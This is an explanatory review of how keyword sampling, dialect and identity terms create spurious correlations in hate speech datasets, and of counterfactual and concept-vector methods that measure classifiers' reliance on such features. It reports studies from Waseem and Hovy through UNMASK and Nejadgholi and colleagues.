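A Twitter dataset that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy released in 2016 shows how keyword searches and prolific authors can create misleading correlations. Waseem and Hovy searched for 17 terms likely to turn up hate, then labelled about 16,000 of the tweets as racist, sexist or neither. Many of the tweets were about whether women should be football commentators. When Wiegand and colleagues ranked the dataset's words by their pointwise mutual information with abuse, "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer" ranked highest. In a Twitter dataset closer to a random sample, the top ten were all insults, slurs or swear words. One account had written 99% of Waseem and Hovy's racist tweets, and two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist ones, so a classifier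 could do well just by recognising those writers' style.

Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although no more than about 5% were abusive.

The correlations also inflated the classifier's score. The classifier reached a macro-F1 of .805 on unseen tweets from the same dataset, which is surprisingly high given that fewer than half of the abusive tweets contained an openly abusive word. Removing 25 topic words that seemed unrelated to abuse lowered the score to .747, and removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to .763. On five other datasets, a classifier trained on these tweets scored between .530 and .617. By contrast, classifiers trained on two datasets closer to random samples, one from Wikipedia and one from Twitter, scored about .85 on each other's posts.

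The other keyword- and topic-based datasets had similar problems. In one, 14.3% of posts were abusive, but almost 80% of the 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts. "Hollywood" was among the words most predictive of abuse because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media.

These datasets differed in platform as well as sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew both random and topic-based samples from each of two collections of comments. On Wikipedia comments, F1 for the abusive class was .66 with random samples and .52 with topic-based ones. On comments from the Civil Comments platform, it was .34 and .29. Topic-based sampling lowered F1 in both collections, but the difference between the collections was larger. Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method. Their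 topic-based samples covered many subjects, and only 6% to 9% of the posts were abusive. When they instead searched Civil Comments for the single word "Trump", 14% of the posts were abusive and F1 rose to .39, above the .34 for random samples. A narrow search therefore doesn't always lower F1, though this one still returned a far smaller share of abusive posts than the 35% in Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

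Keyword search is still the most common method of collecting data in the 135 datasets that *Web(er) of Hate* surveyed in 2025. Of these, 73 used keyword search, 26 drew on particular pages and 25 drew on particular users. A project can use random sampling if it can label enough posts. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), 36 annotators labelled more than 300,000 tweets, some sampled at random and others weighted by engagement.

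Skewed topics also appear in newer research. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports that a test set of implicit hate was heavily skewed towards racism and hatred of Black people. A classifier based on a large language model tended to flag the set's harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hateful.

### African American English and the annotators

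A whole dialect can correlate with a label. African American English is a variety of English used by many, but not all, African Americans and by some other people. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) estimated how likely each tweet in two datasets was to be in this dialect. It used a model that had learned the dialect's typical words from 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data.

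In the 2017 dataset by Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, the dialect estimate correlated at .42 with the label "offensive". In the other dataset, of about 100,000 tweets, it correlated at .35 with "abusive". The correlations with the hate labels were much weaker, at −.06 in the first dataset and .14 in the second, and the .14 fell to .05 when Sap and colleagues left out tweets containing a reclaimed form of the n-word. The correlation with dialect is therefore mainly a problem for detectors of offensive language, and for hate speech detectors whose developers count offensive posts as hateful.

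To test whether annotators contributed to the correlation, Sap and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second saw the tweet and its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the first group said the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. The share was 33.1% in the dialect group and 30.1% in the race group.

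This experiment is an intervention, unlike a word count, because the tweets stayed the same and only the information about them changed. But the second and third groups were also told in their instructions that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, which may account for part of the drop.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained a word-based classifier on each of five Twitter datasets. They ran each classifier on two sets of tweets, one by people whose language resembled that of Black Americans and one by people whose language resembled that of white Americans. The classifiers had 11 negative labels between them, such as racism, harassment and spam, and applied nine of them significantly more often to the Black-aligned tweets. The classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled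 4.9% of Black-aligned tweets and 1.9% of white-aligned tweets as hate speech.

Some of that gap may come from differences in how often the two groups use particular words, so Davidson and colleagues also compared tweets that contained the same word. Most of the gaps persisted but became smaller, and a few reversed. Among tweets with the reclaimed form of the n-word, the classifier trained on the 2017 dataset labelled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 64.5% of white-aligned ones. The researchers didn't know which tweets were abusive, so they could not rule out that abuse was more common in one set than the other.

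They blamed the keywords as well as the annotators. The 2017 dataset began with a search for terms from a large crowdsourced lexicon of hate speech. Some of those terms are common in African American English and appear on Twitter more often than the lexicon's other terms, so the search returned too many tweets in the dialect.

These studies remain the standard evidence on dialect, and the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) still relies on them. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed a corpus in which annotators rated comments on several scales, and found that the cues associated with high hate ratings differed by annotators' race. Researchers cannot repeat that analysis on most datasets, because 78 of the 135 in *Web(er) of Hate* came without information about annotator demographics.

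### Targets on Gab, YouTube, Twitter and Reddit

The target of hate can become a shortcut, just as a word can. Sheth and colleagues built CATCH around differences in targets between platforms, such as more hate about race on Twitter and more about gender on YouTube. Those differences alone don't link a target to the label, which also depends on how often harmless posts mention the same groups.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 hateful posts, including 600 about race and 100 about gender, and 1,000 harmless posts, including 100 about race and 100 about gender. Then 86% of the posts about race are hateful, but only 50% of those about gender. A classifier trained on this dataset can gain accuracy by treating any mention of race as a sign of hate. On a platform with the opposite pattern, it would wrongly flag harmless posts about race and probably miss many hateful ones about gender.

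However, differences between datasets may not reflect differences between platforms. In the data that Sheth and colleagues used, the share of hateful posts was 75.5% for Gab, 62.5% for YouTube, 28.4% for Reddit and 26.5% for Twitter. The Twitter figure is many times higher than the estimated share of abuse on Twitter, so it must be due in large part to how researchers selected the posts. Selection could also explain the mix of targets. One of the sources that Sheth and colleagues cite for racist hate on Twitter is a second dataset by Waseem, which drew on the same keyword search as the tweets about football commentators.

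Some online communities differ greatly in how often they mention particular identity groups. *Identity Construction in a Misogynist Incels Forum* (2023) counted identity terms on a forum for incels, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Posts there mentioned women more than 0.4 times on average, far more often than posts in a collection of white supremacist text. Adding the forum's own slang to the word list raised the number of mentions of all groups from 6.46 million to 8.91 million, so a general list would have missed more than a quarter of them.

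### Relevant words and words a model relies on

Wiegand and colleagues picked their 25 irrelevant topic words by hand from the 100 words that correlated most with abuse, because a slur and the word "football" can both have high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the abusive label. The 2017 Davidson dataset also contains both relevant and irrelevant words that correlate with its labels. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) found that racial and homophobic slurs were the strongest indicators of its "hate speech" label, while terms from African American English indicated "offensive". *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) found that even "is", "the" and the full stop ranked highly.

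Profanity in the same dataset is harder to classify as causal or spurious. *Data Checklist* (2024) estimated how much a small language model could learn about the labels from the tweets, and found that almost all of the useful information was in the profanity. A classifier should use profanity to help predict some hate speech, but one that learned nothing else would miss hate in polite language. *Features or Spurious Artifacts?* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2022) compared data from four platforms and found that different kinds of spurious features need different remedies.

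A correlation in the data doesn't prove that a particular model uses it. In Waseem and Hovy's tweets, football vocabulary, search terms and the habits of a few authors all correlate with the label, and a classifier could rely on any of them. Wiegand and colleagues' classifier benefited from the topic words, but removing them only lowered its score from .805 to .747.

The classifiers in these early studies were also much simpler than today's language models. Davidson and colleagues expected the bias to come mainly from the training data, but acknowledged that a more sophisticated model might reduce or worsen it.

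## Changing the words of a post

To find out whether a classifier uses a word, a researcher can change the word and run the classifier again. If the "hateful" score falls, the word was helping to raise it. This works on any trained classifier, even one whose training data are secret. The difficulty is choosing a replacement for the word.

### Why deleting or masking a word can mislead

The simplest edit deletes the word. Its importance is then the drop in the classifier's score f:

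importance of a word = f(post) − f(post without the word)

Deleting or masking a word produces text unlike the classifier's training data, so the new score may reflect the unusual text as well as the missing word. Deleting "women" from "I hate women" leaves "I hate", which few people would post. Masking replaces the word with the placeholder that marked hidden words in BERT's pretraining. Labelled posts don't contain this placeholder, so fine-tuning doesn't train the classifier to score it.

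*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an extreme example. Suppose BERT learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a researcher measures each word's importance by replacing it with a placeholder. The edited input is then always just the placeholder. The training data contain no information about how to classify it, so the model's output depends largely on accidents such as the random weights that training started from. Hase and colleagues accept that the edit caused the change in output, but they object that people take an importance score to show what the model learned from data, when this score partly reflects those accidents.

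They compared five ways of removing words by taking out 20%, 50% or 80% of the words in each input and measuring how far accuracy fell. Accuracy fell least with two methods, masking the words and blocking the model's attention to them. Averaging over plausible replacement words was often more than ten points worse than the best method. However, accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange the altered input is, because a fluent replacement can change a sentence's meaning so that the original label may no longer be right.

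Training on inputs with words removed helped more than any choice of removal method. When Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training example with most of its words removed, accuracy on edited inputs rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on normal inputs fell by 0.7 points on average. But this training produces a new model, so researchers can't use it to explain a classifier already in use.

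Replacing a word with natural alternatives can hide its importance when the word is easy to predict. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) tested a method that uses BERT to predict a missing word and averages the classifier's score over the predictions, weighted by their probability. In a film review containing "stepping stone", BERT gave "stepping" a probability of 98%, so the average was almost the same as the original score and the word's importance came out near zero. It stayed near zero even when the researchers randomised the classifier's weights.

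Earlier research had found that replacing a word with BERT's guesses worked better than replacing it with zeros or with a symbol for an unknown word, but the test also used BERT's guesses. When Pham and colleagues tested by deleting words instead, deletion did better, and four other tests gave no evidence that BERT's guesses were better. Filling gaps with BERT helped on some measures in a method that removes about half the words at once. Natural replacements therefore seem most useful for large edits, if they differ from the original words.

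### Necessity and sufficiency of a word

Balkır and colleagues designed a method for hate speech classifiers that uses large edits and varied replacements. It gives each word two scores. These apply the ideas of necessity and sufficiency to a classifier's prediction, rather than to whether a post really is hateful. For a post whose i-th word is a, and which the classifier f labels y, they define:

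necessity = P( f(c with word i changed to a′) = y′, given that word i of c is a and f(c) = y )

sufficiency = P( f(c with word i changed to a) = y, given that word i of c is a′ and f(c) = y′ )

Here c is a text similar to the post, a′ is an alternative to the word, and y′ is the other label. Necessity is how often changing the word removes the flag from such texts, and sufficiency is how often inserting the word causes a flag.

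Estimating these probabilities separately for every word would take too many edits, so Balkır and colleagues approximate them:

1. They blank out a random subset of the post's words, merging neighbouring blanks into one gap.
2. A language model fills each gap with one to seven tokens, which are words or word fragments.
3. The classifier labels the result.
4. For a word's necessity, they take the texts in which that word changed and average how often the flag disappeared. A text with k changed words gets a weight proportional to 1/k.
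5. For its sufficiency, they take the texts in which that word stayed and average how often the flag remained, minus a baseline. If the post has n words, a text with k changed words gets a weight of 1/(n−k).

The weights divide the credit among words. If changing four words together removes the flag, each gets a quarter of the credit for necessity. If only one original word remains and the classifier still flags the text, that word gets all the credit for sufficiency.

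Balkır and colleagues filled the gaps using a version of GPT-2 that they had trained further on 130,430 posts labelled neutral. A model also trained on hateful posts would sometimes complete a sentence about women with something hateful. A good classifier would flag the result, and "women" would look sufficient for a hate label even though the new words had caused it. If the replacements are neutral, any remaining flag should come from the words that were kept. The replacements were mostly inoffensive, but their quality varied and tended to fall as the number of gaps grew.

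### Working through "I hate women"

"I hate women" has three words, so there are seven possible sets of words to change. In the table below, the language model produced the replacement "I hate surprises", and the other examples are invented.

| Words changed | Example result | Score it informs for "women" | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| women | "I hate surprises" | necessity | 1 |
| I, women | "They hate surprises" | necessity | 1/2 |
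| hate, women | "I like mornings" | necessity | 1/2 |
| I, hate, women | "See you at noon" | necessity | 1/3 |
| I | "They hate women" | sufficiency | 1/2 |
| hate | "I teach women" | sufficiency | 1/2 |
| I, hate | "A film about women" | sufficiency | 1 |

Consider again the three crude classifiers that all correctly flag "I hate women": the identity rule, the sentiment rule and the combined rule. The sentiment rule flags any text with negative wording. Among the four texts that replace "women", it still flags the two containing "hate" and clears the other two. The necessity of "women" is therefore

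(1/2 + 1/3) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3) ≈ .36

Among the three texts that keep "women", it flags only "They hate women", so sufficiency is (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = .25. This assumes that each set of changes occurs equally often and that the baseline is zero. The same calculation for all three rules gives:

| Classifier | Necessity of "women" | Sufficiency of "women" |
|---|---|---|
| Identity rule | 1 | 1 |
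| Sentiment rule | .36 | .25 |
| Combined rule | 1 | .25 |

The two scores together distinguish the three rules. The combined rule has high necessity and low sufficiency, the pattern Balkır and colleagues expect of a perfect model. The sentiment rule ignores "women", but the word still scores above zero because its scores include the effect of "hate" whenever the two words are changed or kept together. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing classifiers than as absolute measures of reliance on a word.

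### Scores for six classifiers

Balkır and colleagues fine-tuned six BERT classifiers on three datasets: the 2017 Davidson tweets, a larger Twitter collection by Founta and others, and a set of Reddit posts by Vidgen and others. For each dataset, they trained one classifier to detect hate and another to detect abuse in general. They then calculated the scores of "women" and "Muslims" in explicitly hateful HateCheck cases that the classifier had correctly flagged, using about 100 edited texts per word for each score. They made three predictions:

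- Identity terms will have lower necessity in the abuse classifiers, because abuse doesn't need a protected target.
- Classifiers that give an identity term high sufficiency will wrongly flag harmless posts about that group.
- Classifiers that give identity terms low necessity will flag abuse of unprotected targets, such as artists, individuals or cauliflower.

| Classifier | "women": necessity, sufficiency | Harmless posts about women flagged | "Muslims": necessity, sufficiency | Harmless posts about Muslims flagged |
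|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | .82, .29 | 2% | .89, .81 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | .54, .34 | 2% | .65, .82 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate | .58, .21 | 2% | .91, .74 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | .82, .43 | 31% | .83, .41 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate | .96, .71 | 36% | .97, .88 | 82% |
| Vidgen, abuse | .82, .64 | 42% | .82, .88 | 96% |

The first prediction held in five of six comparisons, the exception being "women" in the Davidson classifiers.

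The second had the strongest support. In five of the six classifiers, "Muslims" had a sufficiency of at least .74, and these five flagged at least 78% of neutral or positive posts about Muslims. In the sixth, the word's sufficiency was .41, and the classifier flagged 22% of those posts. Across the table's 12 pairs of classifier and group, sufficiency and the share of harmless posts flagged correlate at about .95, though the pairs aren't independent, since the classifiers share datasets and each appears twice. Still, five of the six classifiers behaved much like the identity rule when a post mentioned Muslims.

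The third prediction held mainly at the extremes. The Founta abuse classifier, which had the lowest necessity for identity terms, flagged 45% of attacks on unprotected groups, 72% of attacks on individuals and 37% of attacks on objects. The Vidgen hate classifier, which had the highest, flagged 2%, 0% and 0%. Three classifiers between these extremes had the same necessity for "women" (.82) but flagged 19%, 26% and 40% of attacks on unprotected groups. The training labels probably explain part of this spread, since an abuse classifier is right to flag "You make me sick", whereas a hate classifier that flags it is making an error because the target has too little influence on its output.

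Using two scores also showed differences that one score missed. SHAP, a popular method that gives each word a single importance score, scored "Muslims" almost the same in the Founta abuse classifier (.39) and the Davidson one (.37). But the Founta classifier flagged 78% of harmless posts about Muslims, while the Davidson classifier flagged 22%. The sufficiency scores, .82 for Founta and .41 for Davidson, reflect that gap.

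Balkır and colleagues repeated the experiment, masking words instead of replacing them with a language model. Necessity scores fell, in one case from .54 to .19, but sufficiency scores barely changed, and the results for all three predictions were about the same. Unnatural inputs therefore changed the size of some scores but not the conclusions. The experiment covers only two groups, explicit hate and one type of model, with a single training run for each classifier. Prompted models need to be tested separately, and audits of them often swap one identity term for another.

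### UNMASK

Balkır and colleagues chose the identity terms in advance. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, built a system that looks for suspicious features automatically and then tests whether a classifier uses them. It has six steps:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for certain words.
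2. The system removes duplicates and has a second language model, Qwen3-32B, check the code. It then tests whether each pattern is associated with a label, repeats the test on held-out examples, and keeps ten patterns.
3. A screening step looks for over-prediction. If a pattern is associated with toxicity, the system checks whether the classifier flags non-toxic texts containing the pattern more often than texts without it.
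4. GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label.
5. The system compares the classifier's output before and after each rewrite:

   shift = P(associated label | rewritten text) − P(associated label | original text)

A pattern counts as exploited if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is significant in a paired t-test, which compares each text with its own rewrite. To reduce the classifier's reliance on exploited patterns, the system builds a training sample in which each pattern appears equally often with each label, then retrains only the classification head on that sample.

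Step 3 alone can't establish causation, because non-toxic comments about religion may differ from other comments in many ways. The rewrites in step 4 are meant to control for those differences.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested UNMASK on sentiment, toxicity, and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). None of their datasets is labelled specifically for hate speech. The closest is a toxicity dataset drawn from Civil Comments, with about 269,000 training comments and annotations for eight identities. GPT-4o generated 1,695 patterns for it. Removing duplicates left 506, checking the code left 418, and removing duplicates again left 223. The system kept ten, and both BERT and RoBERTa exploited all ten.

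Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms for religion, race or sexual orientation. A seventh covered social issues such as racism and sexism, and the other three were frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". In one BERT run, removing religious words lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 43 points, and removing insults lowered it by 67.

Ravuru and Srivastava accept that each shift is only an upper bound on its pattern's own effect, because GPT-4o tried to remove all the patterns a comment contained. A fall credited to religious words may therefore come partly from the removal of an insult. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, interjections no longer had a significant effect on BERT, but the other nine patterns did.

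The inference results show that a model does not necessarily exploit a pattern that is associated with a label. The pattern with the strongest association was "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten, yet the test did not show that either model exploited it. That test had only 27 usable rewrites, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Three other patterns provide better evidence, because BERT exploited them and RoBERTa did not, although both models had trained on the same data.

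For toxicity, Ravuru and Srivastava divided test comments into 16 groups, toxic and non-toxic for each of the eight identities. They measured robustness by worst-group accuracy, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. Retraining raised it from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, while BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. An earlier study that used human annotations to balance the groups had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with BERT.

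Most of that gain didn't depend on the strict causal test. Balancing all ten patterns raised BERT to 70.7%, 1.2 points less than balancing just the nine that passed, and results varied by more than that between training runs. RoBERTa did no better with nine patterns than with ten. The choice of candidates mattered more than the test. Balancing the ten single words with the highest pointwise mutual information with toxicity, all of them insults, raised BERT to only 64.8%.

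Reducing reliance on identity terms can also make a classifier miss abuse. With another retraining method, the patterns from UNMASK gave higher accuracy than simpler lists on non-toxic comments for each of the eight identities, but lower accuracy on toxic comments.

### Making a detector less sensitive to particular words

Tiwari, Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection via Mitigating Spurious Correlations*, used word changes during training. They wanted a detector that keeps working when people alter the words that usually give hate away. In their causal graph, a writer's hidden intent influences both a set of listed words and the rest of the post, and both of these influence the label. They measured the strength of the arrow from the listed words to the label by asking how much the prediction would change if the detector had to average over the possible listed words instead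 of reading the actual one. Their training method penalises that strength:

loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × loss after averaging over the listed words

A λ of 0 gives ordinary training, while a λ of 1 trains the detector only on the averaged predictions. With λ at 0.5, the detector's macro-F1 on unaltered posts was .77, compared with .84 for ordinary BERT, but it did much better than BERT on posts with altered words. The method needs a list of words in advance, and Tiwari and colleagues warn that it may do worse if the list is incomplete.

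They also call the link between the listed words and the label spurious, although their own graph has an arrow from one to the other. Some of those words help make a post hateful. If "love" and "hate" were both on the list, a detector that ignored which listed word a post contained would treat "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants" the same. The detector therefore becomes more robust partly by discarding information that is sometimes necessary.

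### Several causes in one sentence

Changing one word at a time can also hide a real cause. *Revealing the Limitations of Exploiting Causal Effects to Resolve Linguistic Spurious Correlations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "This movie is excellent and marvelous". If "excellent" is replaced, the review is still positive because of "marvelous", so "excellent" seems to have little effect. Similarly, if a post contains two slurs, removing either one leaves the post hateful.

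They measured the problem in Kindle book reviews by estimating how much a positive word raises the probability that a sentence is positive. The average effect was .547 when the rest of the sentence had equal numbers of positive and negative words. It fell to .459, .289 and .239 when the rest had one, two and three more positive words than negative ones. A researcher who treats every word with an effect below some threshold as a shortcut could therefore discard real causes.

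Cheng and colleagues propose using necessity and sufficiency instead of the average effect. They estimate both from labelled sentences rather than from a classifier's response to edits. Let p₁ be the probability that a text is toxic with a certain word in it, and p₀ the probability without the word and with the rest unchanged. If the word can only make a text more toxic, their formulas simplify to:

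- effect = p₁ − p₀
- necessity = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁
- sufficiency = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Invented numbers for one insult in two posts show what this changes:

| Rest of the post | p₀ | p₁ | Effect | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | .30 | .90 | .60 | .67 | .86 |
| Already insulting | .90 | .98 | .08 | .08 | .80 |

Sufficiency stays high in the second post because it measures the word's effect as a share of the largest increase in toxicity still possible. Necessity falls along with the effect, since the post would probably be toxic without the word. The remedy therefore depends mainly on sufficiency.

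The formulas assume that whenever a word affects the label, it pushes it in the same direction. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that words such as "not" break this assumption. Hate speech has more exceptions than film reviews do, because a slur can be used as an attack in one post but reclaimed, or quoted with disapproval, in another.

Their results on toxicity were mixed. They used the necessity and sufficiency scores to pick out spurious words in Wikipedia comments and tweets, and checked the choices against human judgements. Ranking words by these scores alone was less accurate than ranking them by average effect, at 29% against 42% for the comments and 61% against 63% for the tweets. The scores did better only when the researchers also trained a model on words that people had already judged, reaching 63% against 55% for the comments and 75% against 74% for the tweets.

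A later version, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), adds a training step meant to strengthen the influence of causal words and weaken that of spurious ones. Its tests cover only sentiment. When BERT was trained on one kind of review and tested on another, the method raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.1 points over ordinary training, but by less than one point over the best method based on average effects.

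### What moves the model and what makes a post hateful

UNMASK prompted GPT-4o for shortcuts, meaning patterns that were not essential to the task, and GPT-4o proposed insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Insults had the largest effect of the ten patterns on both classifiers. But calling someone an idiot is often what makes a comment toxic, so a large effect alone doesn't show that a pattern is a shortcut.

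UNMASK tested 13 patterns made up of words such as "excellent" and "terrible" on two sentiment datasets and found that BERT exploited none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because such words express what the task measures. Their explanation doesn't account for the difference between the sentiment and toxicity results, because insults express toxicity in much the same way.

In this test, a rewrite has to keep the correct label, so a positive review that loses "excellent" must remain positive in some other way. A classifier that recognises the remaining praise will give nearly the same output. The test therefore measures whether a classifier depends on a particular wording, and a perfect classifier would pass for every pattern, whether or not the pattern helps to cause the label. The large shift for insults suggests that BERT has trouble recognising toxicity without them, which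 matters for detecting implicit hate, but it doesn't show that insults are irrelevant to toxicity. Some of the shift may be reasonable, since a comment can become milder and still count as toxic.

These edits show what affects the classifier's output, but a person still has to judge whether the output should have changed. Balkır and colleagues could treat the flags on harmless posts about Muslims as errors because HateCheck's annotators had already agreed that those posts were not hateful. Sentiment is harder to test by changing words because it can be spread across a whole sentence, so some researchers look for it in the model's internal representations instead.

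## Measuring the use of sentiment inside the model

Rewriting a post to change its sentiment tends to change other things too. Researchers can instead work with the numbers inside the classifier. A RoBERTa-base classifier represents a whole post as a list of 768 numbers, or a point in a 768-dimensional space. If negative posts tend to lie in one direction from other posts, a researcher can find that direction and calculate whether moving a post along it raises the hate speech score.

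### Concept activation vectors

A direction that stands for a human concept is a concept activation vector. Been Kim and colleagues used such vectors in 2018 to study image classifiers, for example to test whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". For text, the method has four steps:

1. The researcher writes sentences that express the concept, such as "They are terrible." for negative sentiment.
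2. The classifier turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the researcher derives a direction v from these lists. One way is to average them. Another is to train a simple linear classifier to separate the concept sentences from random texts, and to take the direction perpendicular to the boundary between them.
3. For a large set of unrelated texts, the researcher calculates how the label's score would change if each text's representation moved very slightly along v.
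4. The researcher repeats this with many samples of concept sentences, and compares the results with directions derived from random texts.

The change in step 3 is a derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(r(x)) · v

Here r(x) is the classifier's representation of text x, and h is the function that turns a representation into the label's raw score. S(x) is positive if a small step towards the concept raises the score. Two summary measures follow:

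direction score = number of texts with S(x) > 0 / number of texts

magnitude score = sum of the positive values of S(x) / number of texts

If the derivatives for four texts are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2, the direction score is 3/4 = .75 and the magnitude score is 0.6/4 = .15. The direction score measures how consistently the concept raises the label's score, and the magnitude score measures how strongly.

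A direction score of 0 means that the step raised the model's score for none of the texts. The concept may still have an effect, since the step may have lowered the score for all of them. If the classification head only computed a weighted sum, the derivative would be the same for every text, and each direction could only score 0 or 1. RoBERTa's head is only slightly more complicated, which probably explains why so many published direction scores are close to 0 or 1.

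### Sentiment in a toxicity classifier

In 2022, Nejadgholi and colleagues calculated direction scores for a public RoBERTa classifier that Laura Hanu had trained on more than 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments. The classifier scores each comment separately for toxicity and for several types of toxicity, including insult, threat and identity attack. Hanu also trained it to predict which identity groups a comment mentions, which reduced its bias against harmless comments about those groups.

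The researchers divided sentiment into five levels and chose 100 common adjectives that can describe people for each level. They put the adjectives into the template "They are ___." and averaged 50 sentences at a time to get 100 directions per level. They used 1,000 random tweets as the unrelated texts. As a check, they added the sentences to random tweets and measured how much the predicted probability of each label rose.

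| Adjectives | Toxicity: direction score | Toxicity: rise in probability | Insult: direction score | Insult: rise in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | .87 | .22 | .92 | .17 |
| Negative | .47 | .12 | .77 | .10 |
| Neutral | 0 | .01 | 0 | .02 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very positive | 0 | −.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Profane | .88 | .27 | .89 | .16 |

Negative sentiment therefore raised the scores for toxicity and insult but had almost no effect on the other labels. The direction score of very negative sentiment was 0 for identity attack and .01 for threat, which is reasonable because "They are terrible." contains neither the name of a group nor a threat.

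The rises in probability are the more direct evidence because they come from an ordinary edit to the input. Only the adjective after "They are" changes, so it must account for the difference between .22 and −.01. The direction score helps show how the classifier represents the adjectives. When the researchers mixed very negative and very positive sentences into one artificial concept, adding them raised the probability of toxicity by .11, almost as much as the negative sentences did. But the mixture's direction score was only .01, compared with .47 for negative sentiment. A high score thus suggests that the classifier represents the concept's words similarly, rather than reacting to each one separately.

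The concept may mix sentiment with condemnation. Very negative adjectives that describe people, such as "terrible", are often insults. The experiment can't show whether the classifier responds to negative feeling or to condemnation unless the list also includes many negative adjectives that condemn no one, such as "grieving".

### Sentiment about a named group

Nejadgholi and colleagues then replaced "They" with the seven groups from HateCheck, and with "These people" and "These things" for comparison. An unbiased classifier should respond to sentiment about each group much as it does to sentiment about "these people".

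| Subject of the sentence | Toxicity: very negative | Toxicity: neutral | Toxicity: very positive | Identity attack: very positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These people | .93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Women | .99 | .24 | 0 | 0 |
| Trans people | .97 | .78 | 0 | .02 |
| Immigrants | .98 | .86 | 0 | .30 |
| Muslims | 1.00 | .96 | .57 | .97 |
| Black people | 1.00 | .99 | .92 | .99 |
| Gay people | 1.00 | .99 | .93 | .99 |
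| Disabled people | .41 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Toxicity scores come close to the expected pattern only for women. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, a step towards even a very positive sentence, such as "Black people are wonderful", raised the toxicity score of most tweets and the identity attack score of nearly all of them.

Nejadgholi and colleagues include insult among the labels that such a sentence would make more likely, but it is an exception in their detailed scores. For all seven groups, the direction score for insult was 0 when the sentiment was very positive. The classifier had evidently learned that praise is not an insult, but hadn't learned that it is not toxic.

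For disabled people, the classifier made the opposite error. Negative adjectives had a direction score of only .01 for toxicity and .13 for insult. Very negative ones reached .41 and .70, so the classifier responded to some hostility towards this group, but far less than for other groups. The score for identity attack was 0 at every level of sentiment.

Two other labels gave odd results for single groups. When the subject was Muslims, negative and very negative adjectives raised the threat score for about a third of the tweets, although the sentences contained no threat. The same adjectives raised it for almost no tweets with any other group. When the subject was gay people, sentences at every level of sentiment raised the score for sexually explicit content in at least 73% of tweets.

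Nejadgholi and colleagues call this a failure of procedural fairness, which requires a classifier to give a feature similar weight for different groups. Hanu's training aimed at fair outcomes, such as similar error rates, and evidently left the unequal use of sentiment in place. The direction score counts tweets and ignores the size of the effect, so the toxicity score could rise by very different amounts for condemning gay people and praising them, even though their direction scores are 1.00 and .93. These scores show that praise doesn't cancel the effect of the identity term, but they don't rule out an effect of sentiment. The experiment also used only one sentence pattern.

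### False global sufficiency

In 2023, Nejadgholi and colleagues added the magnitude score and compared three public RoBERTa classifiers:

- Jigsaw, trained on comments from Wikipedia and Civil Comments
- Civil Comments, which is Hanu's classifier again
- TweetEval, trained on about 12,000 tweets labelled for offensive language

They asked whether any of these classifiers treats negative emotion as enough for an abuse label. A concept is globally sufficient for a label if every text that contains the concept has the label. Not every text that contains negative emotion is abusive, so a classifier that flags all such texts has learned a false global sufficiency.

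To measure this, they needed a set of texts that all contain the concept, half of them abusive and half harmless. They calculated the classifier's accuracy on the set at every possible threshold, which is the probability above which the classifier flags a text. They then defined:

false sufficiency = 1 − area under the curve of accuracy against threshold

On a balanced set, this reduces to a simple comparison of averages:

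false sufficiency = ½ × [1 − (mean probability for abusive texts − mean probability for harmless texts)]

False sufficiency is 0 for a classifier that gives every abusive text a probability of 1 and every harmless text a probability of 0. It is .50 for a classifier that gives both kinds of text the same average probability.

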